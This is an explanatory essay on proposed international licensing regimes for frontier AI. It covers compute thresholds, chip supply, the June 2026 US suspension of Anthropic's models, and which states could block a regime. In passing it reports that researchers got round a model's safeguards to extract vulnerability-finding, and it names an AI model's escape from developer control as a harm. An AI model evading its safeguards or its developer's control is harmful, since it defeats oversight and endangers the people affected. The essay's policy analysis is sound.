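# International licensing of frontier AI and the power of less advanced states to block it

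## What a licence for frontier AI would control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These systems write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and only a handful of companies can afford to build them. A licence is permission that must be obtained before an activity begins and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Researchers and politicians have proposed licences for frontier AI since at least 2023, and some proposals would give the decision to an international body or a group of states acting together. No such multilateral regime exists. Whether states that are behind in AI could block one depends partly on voting rules and bargaining, but first on what a licence would take away from them. Understanding that requires knowing roughly how companies build these models.

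### Compute, chips and weights

A model begins as an enormous set of random numbers, called parameters or "weights". During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers as the model processes huge quantities of data, until they form a program that can do useful things. Most developers then keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone with enough hardware can run or modify a copy of such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

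Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single additions or multiplications). The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase. Regulators have tended to set the threshold at 10²⁶, five times the figure for GPT-4.

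To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 AI chips (data-centre processors built for training or running large models), all working and linked together. This estimate assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity, both round numbers for illustration. At that rate, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which is more than was needed to train GPT-2.

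An installation of that size appeals to regulators in large part because it is expensive and hard to hide. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before the run starts, whereas the model's abilities often become clear only after training or release. Compute therefore serves as a stand-in for danger. Belfield acknowledges that his schemes would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms cut the computation needed, or if developers learned to spread training over many distant sites. He also expects governments to raise the compute threshold over time so that it still catches only a few systems.

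### Three points at which to require permission

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, RAND Corporation policy analyst Smith (2024) divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a government could require a licence for any of them. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres that hold the chips, while OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A government could also combine these into a single licence, or license only the release and make approval depend on how the training went.

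Who a licence affects depends on the stage at which it applies. A licence to buy chips in bulk affects anyone who wants a large data centre, including a state that only wants to run other people's frontier models. A licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP directly affects a few companies, while elsewhere it mostly restricts training that people hope to do rather than training they already do. Refusing a licence to release a model deprives users everywhere, most of whom live outside the developer's country.

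Licensing only the release of models would not be enough. As Smith points out, a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before the developer applied to release it. The power to withdraw a licence is also nearly useless for open-weight models, because other people already have copies once the model is released.

### Permission and its weaker relatives

People often use "licensing" to describe much weaker duties. The term is best kept for rules that let an authority refuse permission in advance.

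New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deliberately lets developers train and release frontier models without official approval, so it is not a licensing law. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, but these audits check compliance and are not permits.

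A government can also have the power to stop a release without a licensing system. Anthropic, a leading US developer, has circulated a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer could release the model unless the government won in court, whereas a licence would require the developer to obtain approval first.

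In international schemes, certification applies to states rather than companies. An international body certifies that a state's own regulation of AI meets an agreed standard. Certification alone does not permit or forbid anything, but it starts to work like a licence once something valuable depends on it, as in Belfield's proposal to bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips.

An export control, by contrast, does require a licence, but only when goods or technology go abroad. Under US law, even giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The exporting state writes the rule alone. An importing state can complain or look for another supplier, but it has no vote.

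### Who has the frontier, and who has the chips

In late 2026 frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. The strongest American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trail them and publish the weights of many of their models. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, considers this concentration the main obstacle to any UN role, since neither country seems eager to open its laboratories to outsiders.

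Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them largely in Taiwan. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and much of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. Belfield counts one to three companies in the world at many steps of this supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list. Although none of them leads in building models, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are therefore supplier states, with control over something that others cannot soon replace.

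"Less advanced state" covers countries with very little in common. The most important division is between states whose frontier developers trail the leaders and states with no frontier developer.

China is the obvious runner-up, and France, the home of Mistral, is a much smaller one. A runner-up already has engineers, chips and companies at work, and a freeze on larger training runs would hold it behind the leader, which would keep the better models it had already trained. A runner-up also has leverage under any voting rules, because it can carry on training. If China stayed outside a licensing regime, some of the world's strongest developers would be unlicensed, and any of them could publish model weights for anyone to download.

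For a state with no frontier developer, the same freeze removes the possibility, perhaps a remote one, of having one later. Any immediate loss depends on how the state uses AI.

Rich chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are spending heavily on data centres. A chip licence would affect them immediately, but a training licence would hardly affect them unless they meant to rent their machines to someone training a frontier model. They have the capital, energy and sites that developers want, but they depend on other countries for chips, so their position is weaker than one would expect from their budgets.

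India, Brazil and Indonesia belong to another group, the large developing economies. Their governments have reason to care about the price and terms on which their firms can use foreign models, and about keeping open the chance to build a domestic industry later. Their leverage comes from their large markets and their diplomatic influence, as smaller countries sometimes follow them.

Most small states have neither the money nor the market to exert influence, and for many of them a vote is the only leverage. It gives them a great deal of power if every state must consent, but almost none otherwise. They may also have reason to want a regime. Accascina notes that British and American government institutes test frontier models before release, by voluntary agreement with the developers, and he asks why the other 191 states should go without that assurance. A small state could not easily build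 such an institute, but an international one might serve it well.

Some states fit more than one of these groups. Singapore is small, rich and a large buyer of chips, and South Korea has its own model developers as well as memory factories. The blocking argument depends on the fact that the states with the most to lose from a training cap are few and capable, while most votes in a universal body belong to states that could not train a frontier model anyway.

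### Licensing as it exists: the suspension of June 2026

What licensing exists today is national. The United States requires licences to sell advanced chips to many destinations, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) records that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil were added on 19 November. The clearest case of licensing for models lasted less than three weeks.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June the US government directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's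 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would suspend both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

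According to Mayer Brown, both grounds were a stretch. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress described the action as a licence requirement on the public distribution of a frontier model and asked what criteria would have to be met to lift it.

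It is still unclear whether the danger justified the order. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's complaint that the company had not responded seriously to the warning. But if the test results are right, the order withheld from foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor. Any licensing scheme with a capable state outside it would have the same problem.

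On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained restricted. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, though Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models.

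None of this came from a licensing statute. Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and disavowed "overly burdensome regulation". OpenAI nevertheless limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. The November chip rule has since repealed the one formal US control on exporting model weights, a January 2025 regulation that the administration had declined to enforce. The powers Lutnick cited in June do not rest on that regulation.

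Foreign governments had no formal role in these decisions, although their citizens and companies also lost access. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Conner's list of unanswered questions includes whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments.

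## Proposed international licensing schemes

The international schemes that researchers have proposed since 2023 would give at least some foreign governments a say in decisions like those of June 2026. The schemes differ in what needs permission, how large a project must be before the rules apply, who decides, and which states they depend on. A scheme may depend on a state because the rules give it a vote that it can withhold, or because it controls something the scheme needs, such as a chip factory or a large market, even if it has no special vote. Many countries with a vote in a universal body could stay away without doing much damage to the scheme.

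### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. It would set minimum standards and certify the states that met them. National regulators, rather than the organization, would license companies under domestic laws covering frontier models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use.

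Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 1,000 of them reach 10²⁴ in 29 days, so the two thresholds cover projects of a similar size. Before starting, a developer would have to tell its regulator about the training method, data and hardware. Data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

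Certifying states rather than firms is partly meant to protect secrets. An international inspector who studied the most advanced firms closely enough to judge their safety would also learn how they build their models. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that governments oversee their own firms and that the international organisation examine the governments. They note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to discover technological secrets. A small state without the staff to regulate AI could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

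The proposal leaves the organisation's legal form and voting rule open. The organisation could be part of the United Nations, a private non-profit, or a partnership between governments and companies. Its board could reserve some seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, and others for states behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues also mention weighting votes by GDP and deciding by consensus, though they think consensus tends to favour powerful states in practice. They admit that governing the organisation would be difficult because the great powers' shared interest in regulating AI is less clear than their shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

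A group of aligned states could found the organisation without a treaty granting it special powers, so a state far from the frontier would have no formal means of stopping them. States with large markets matter much more, because members would put pressure on others by refusing imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps by withholding chips. In the strictest version, every member must write these trade rules into its own law. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could then undo that obligation for everyone, or even end the agreement.

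They also expected the leading states to adopt domestic licensing, or something close to it, within a few years, which would have given the international body national systems to align. Neither New York's RAISE Act nor the federal framework of 2026 requires licensing or anything close to it, so the body would have little American licensing law to certify.

### Making chips depend on compliance

Belfield's scheme, in a paper written in 2024 and posted in 2025, centres on the chip supply, which Trager and colleagues had treated as an optional sanction. His International AI Agency would write standards and check companies and data centres directly, at first by remote monitoring and perhaps later through visits. The national rules it checked would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a regulator might eventually have to approve such runs before they started.

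A separate Secure Chips Agreement would require exporting states to withhold large quantities of the newest AI chips from any state that the agency had not found compliant, and to reconsider once it complied. Belfield bases this on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

Only the supplier states would have to take part. Belfield lists these as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date so quickly that a buyer cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, because the United States and China are hostile to each other, China objects to existing export controls and Western states fear espionage.

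Most less advanced states would have no part in adopting this agreement and so could not vote it down, but supplier states could undermine it by refusing to cooperate. If the Netherlands declined to restrict its lithography machines, for instance, an excluded state could start equipping its own chip factories. A small membership reduces the number of possible holdouts but gives each a stronger bargaining position.

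Leaving China out also has a drawback. Withholding chips slows a developer that needs to import them, but it imposes no obligations on one that already has a large stock or can buy from domestic factories. Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, away from an independent chip supply chain. Even if he is right, the models that Chinese companies can already train would remain unlicensed.

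Belfield acknowledges that critics may attack the agreement as they attack the NPT, for dividing the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent losing access to chips. He answers that export controls already affect the whole market, and that his scheme would at least offer excluded states a way to regain access. This is a reasonable answer to states that cannot buy advanced chips now, but it is less persuasive for those that can.

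### Capping the size of training runs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposed schemes. One of the earliest is the global compute cap that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023. It sets a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review. The threshold is half the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a single chip could reach it in about a month. The cap would forbid any training run above the threshold, whereas Belfield would allow a very large run if it met the required standard.

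Other proposals chose higher figures, but Scholefield and colleagues find that international proposals generally set lower thresholds than national rules do. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, for example, and a 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold for developers at 10²⁶.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, turned the idea of a cap into a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that it would lead to human extinction if it were created before anyone knew how to control it, and they want to delay it, possibly for decades.

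The draft by Scher and colleagues replaces the single cap with bands. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Developers would need permission for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while training below 10²² would be unrestricted. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The upper limit was already strict in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. People could keep using those models.

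The draft also limits where chips can be, because inspectors have to find them before they can check how they are used. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own that many. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold, but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

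A treaty that sets its licensing threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²⁶ must cover many more countries, including many that nobody would call contenders in AI. If a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips, one of 10²⁴ takes about 290. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost roughly $900 million and $9 million respectively, excluding buildings and electricity. Few governments could find or attract the larger sum for one project, but almost any could find the smaller.

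A training run slightly above that threshold would not be especially dangerous today, since models well above it are in everyday use. Scher and colleagues worry about what the same amount of computation could achieve later. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Their draft therefore also bans much of the research that produces such improvements and limits developers in the permitted band to an approved list of techniques.

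Belfield's threshold, by contrast, would rise over time. For a less advanced state, a rising threshold mostly affects foreign companies, while a fixed or falling one may eventually cover domestic companies too.

### Who would decide under the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues give control of their agreement to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so either country can block a proposal, and each can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments can take effect without their consent.

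The power to license is equally concentrated. A developer in any member state who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. A Brazilian university, for example, could need both approvals to train a model with a two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute. The commentary says developers in this range only have to report their plans, but the article itself requires approval.

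Supplier states would lose control over some of their own exports. Members could generally sell one another AI chips, but any sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus. The United States or China could therefore stop ASML from selling a machine to Japan.

The same rule applies to inspections of suspicious sites. A party can request one, but the council must approve it by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion. As written, China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory, but India could not. The two leading states would instead monitor each other largely through their own intelligence services, and both would have full access to the technical body's information.

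Scher and colleagues defend giving vetoes only to the United States and China on practical grounds. They argue that no agreement would work without these two countries, and that the rules can keep up with the technology more easily if fewer governments must approve each change. They accept that other powerful states, including the remaining permanent members of the UN Security Council, would join only if the agreement suited their interests, and they leave further council seats to negotiation. Each new seat would come with a veto, so if Britain, France and Russia negotiated seats, five governments could block a decision instead of two.

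Taiwan is a particular problem because its chip factories are indispensable but China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without becoming a party, as it has done with the NPT, and accept inspections under a separate arrangement. Taiwan would then have no vote, even though the draft needs its cooperation.

### Treatment of states that stay outside

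This agreement would restrict states that decline to join. Members would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes many ordinary processors. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

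If any state, member or not, appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members could use sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during the notice period it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

Scher and colleagues include these measures because they think a halt must cover every country. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, and propose that the coalition pressure or coerce the rest.

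A less advanced state would have no vote to block the agreement, but it could still undermine it by hosting a large cluster. The draft relies on force, or the threat of it, to deal with this. That assumes the United States and China are alarmed enough to act together against a third country, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was concerned enough even to halt its own development.

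### Pausing a project after an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic arrangement, a conditional AI safety treaty. Development above a compute threshold could continue under strict oversight, with auditors examining the models and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee these audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a pause would be closer to withdrawing a licence than to refusing one at the outset.

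The treaty relies less on a number and more on judgement than the 2023 caps did. A state could accept the threshold and still dispute a finding that one of its companies must stop. It would often have grounds to do so, because the science of evaluation is immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a test can significantly alter a model's score, and that the British institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

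Under such uncertainty, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that their systems are safe. Righetti, another researcher in the review, assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests tests that would be hard to dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A government that wants its developers to continue will prefer to leave the burden with the regulator.

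Less advanced states may also question who runs the institutes. In early 2025 Scholefield and colleagues listed institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network that began with these members would let rich states judge everyone else's projects. With a high threshold, however, it would review few projects outside the United States and China. The treaty depends most on those two governments, because auditors can do little if a developer refuses them access and its government supports the refusal.

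### Non-proliferation, verified limits and monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three broad forms of international control: non-proliferation, verified limits and an international monopoly. Each form requires sacrifices from different states.

Under non-proliferation, the states that have a technology keep others from getting it. Belfield's chip agreement largely works this way. It requires the suppliers to cooperate but does not need the consent of the states they exclude. Those states would have an obvious grievance, especially if the suppliers kept building larger models. Belfield's proposal would reduce this problem by making chips available to any state that meets the agency's standards, though the members would still write them.

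Verified limits restrain the leading states as well. Each participant accepts a cap and lets the others check its compliance. This appears fairer but is much harder to start, because the leading states must give up something they are already doing and trust inspections of their rivals. Scher and colleagues combine such limits among members with strict non-proliferation towards everyone else.

Under an international monopoly, one joint project does all the work above a certain level of training compute, and national projects stop. In a 2023 paper, Miotti and Wasil proposed reserving training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar plan by Bilge, in which a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop models above 10²³ FLOP and nobody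 could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4.

Belfield describes a version for allies only, in which an American-led partnership of governments and companies would gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He thinks rising costs make this plausible. By 2030 a single training run could need 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and five gigawatts of power, which would put it beyond the means of almost any company. But the partnership would not have a world monopoly as long as China kept its own developers.

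A monopoly would require the largest concession from the state with the best developers, which would have to merge them into a project it did not fully control. A state with no frontier developer would give up only a possible future project of its own, and may get a share of the results in return. Its refusal to join would do little harm unless it hosted developers who wanted to stay out.

### Whose refusal would be fatal

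A state's refusal defeats a licensing scheme if the scheme cannot control what it was meant to control without that state. The United States could defeat every one of these proposals because of its developers and chip designers. China's power to do so varies by proposal. Belfield would begin without China, while Scher and colleagues give it a veto from the start.

A universal cap is the scheme most vulnerable to refusal by smaller countries. A developer who disliked the cap could move to any state with enough electricity and chips and a willing government, even if that state had no engineers or AI industry of its own. Exporters could make this harder by withholding chips, but the cap would then depend on the supplier states as well. The last column below is inferred from what each scheme has to control, because the proposals do not rank states in this way.

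| Proposal | What the rules cover | Who decides | Whose refusal would be fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres above 1,000 chips | National regulators, in states that an international body certifies; voting rule left open | The United States, or several large markets together; possibly one key market in the strictest version |
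| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Training above 10²¹ FLOP | Member states, which review the threshold at least once a year | The United States, China, or any other state able and willing to host a large cluster |
| Belfield, written 2024 | Training above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and bulk imports of the newest chips | National regulators and chip exporters, with an international agency checking compliance | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea |
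| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Development above a compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes, which can order a pause | The United States or China, as home of the main developers |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with a ban above that; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States or China; Taiwan, if it would not cooperate; any host of a large cluster that the coalition could not cut off or disable |

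## How a state can block a licensing regime

A government can try to block a licensing regime in four ways. It can vote against it where one vote can block it, refuse to ratify a treaty that needs its ratification, delay the talks through procedure, or stay outside the regime and host developers who want to avoid a licence. Hosting requires electricity and chips, but the other three require only a place in the negotiations.

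### Four ways to block

A single member can block a decision in any body that decides by unanimity, where every member must vote in favour, or by consensus, where a decision passes unless a member formally objects. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments have negotiated several of the main arms-control treaties, works by consensus, so any member can stop a text there. Under the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would start with the power to block decisions on AI.

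After signing a treaty, a government must ratify it, or formally consent to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty binds no state until it meets the conditions in its entry-into-force clause. Some clauses require only a certain number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, needed 65, from any states. Other clauses list particular states that must ratify, and any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone by not ratifying, even if it has signed.

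A state can use procedure to delay a treaty by objecting to an agenda, a negotiating mandate or the forwarding of a report. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that the Geneva conference set up a subsidiary body on nuclear testing only in 1982, and that disagreement over its mandate then prevented tangible progress for years. Substantive negotiations began in 1994. A government can delay in this way without admitting that it opposes the treaty's aim. In AI, even a short delay could do damage. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, then after a two-year argument over a mandate, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

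Other states can still sign a treaty if one state stays outside and hosts unlicensed development, but the treaty may then fail to control what they wanted to control. How much harm the outsider does depends on the technology. China and France never joined the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both went on testing above ground. The treaty still restrained its members, and France stopped testing in the atmosphere after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973. A single host could do more damage to an AI regime than France did to the test ban, because an unlicensed open-weight model could spread everywhere, while one country's atmospheric tests did not give any other country a bomb.

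### Free-riding and cheating

An uncooperative state may be free-riding or blocking, though people sometimes call both free-riding. A free-rider wants the regime to exist but would prefer that others pay for it. For example, a country might use licensed foreign models without signing the treaty or contributing to the inspectorate. The members would lose its contribution, but the regime would continue. A blocking state either prefers no regime or threatens to prevent one until it gets better terms.

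A state can also join the regime and then cheat, by accepting the limit on training while running a large cluster that it has not declared. Cheating needs a different response from a refusal to join. Inspectors can look for a member's undeclared cluster, and the treaty gives them some right to do so, but they can do nothing about a state that never agreed to inspection. Offering that state better terms would not help anyone find a member's hidden chips.

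Free-riding can be hard to distinguish from blocking when a state stays outside a licensing regime to attract developers. Like a free-rider, the state profits from the restraint of others, but if enough developers move there, it destroys that restraint.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that less advanced states can block international licensing is really an argument with four premises:

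1. The state expects to be worse off inside the regime than outside it.
2. The regime needs the state's consent or cooperation.
3. Nobody can compensate the state enough, or make refusal costly enough, to change its decision.
4. The other states will not go ahead without it.

If all four are true, the regime fails. If any one of them is false, it need not.

A state that would gain by joining a licensing regime may pretend otherwise to get better terms, and negotiations can collapse because someone misjudges how far to push. But there is some deal the state would rather accept than lose. Whether the regime needs the state's consent matters just as much as whether the state would gain by joining. Bhutan voted against the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 without affecting it, because the treaty did not require Bhutan's ratification.

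Concessions can win over a state that objects to a treaty. China came close to rejecting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty over the rules for inspecting suspicious sites. In August 1996 the United States agreed that inspections would need at least 30 votes in the treaty's Executive Council, and China signed. Sometimes the other states go ahead without the holdouts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, although China and France, both nuclear powers, did not join until 1992.

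Whether a licensing regime needs a state in order to work is a separate question from whether governments will start the regime without that state. Governments can decide that an incomplete regime is better than none, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They can also make a treaty conditional on one country's consent, even if it would have worked tolerably well without that country.

The premises also affect one another. A state that refuses to join stays in the world as it is now if the others then give up, but if they go ahead, it may be left outside a functioning regime whose members will not sell it chips. The same government could sensibly refuse if it expected the others to give up and join if it expected them to go ahead, so its decision depends partly on whether it believes they are bluffing about going ahead without it.

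### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, turned the offer down. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examined this history for lessons about AI.

The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee completed in March 1946 with the help of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee believed that inspection alone could not stop a country from making bombs, so it proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and other bomb materials and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could run their own power reactors, but the authority would license and inspect them. It would also spread its plants across several countries, so that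 no state would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Miotti and Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium has much the same structure.

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. As a first step he asked for a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its own bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

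The Soviet Union expected, with good reason, to lose from Baruch's plan. The survey could have shown American planners which mines and plants to bomb, and the United States could have walked away after getting the results, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, the secrecy of their atomic progress and the secrecy of their uranium reserves, and that the plan would make them show both before the game started. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that a country's rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in that country's technological lead.

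How much the Soviet Union stood to lose depended on how soon it could build its own bomb, and the two sides disagreed about that. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet uranium was too poor to use without a revolution in extraction techniques. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and thought he could catch up. His scientists tested one in August 1949. A leading state has little reason to offer much if it thinks its rival is far behind, but a rival that expects to catch up soon will want a great deal. If Belfield's estimate of how far China is from an independent chip supply is wrong, it could mislead American negotiators in the same way.

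The regime needed Soviet cooperation. In the final vote, in December 1946, ten governments supported the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. This vote must have taken place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, rather than in the Security Council as Zaidi and Dafoe state, because twelve governments took part and the Council had only eleven members. The abstentions amounted to a veto because the commission reported to the Council, where the Soviet Union could stop any further action.

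Still, the Soviet refusal was probably decisive because the Soviet Union could build bombs outside the treaty, whatever the voting rule. Baruch spent much of his effort attacking the veto, and American critics including Wallace, the diplomat Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought he was fighting over the wrong thing. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, and a Security Council veto would not stop them. With or without a veto, the authority could not control the world's uranium or prevent the building of new bombs while a great power with its own mines and physicists stayed outside. China would be in a similar position under any AI regime that tried to license the world's strongest developers.

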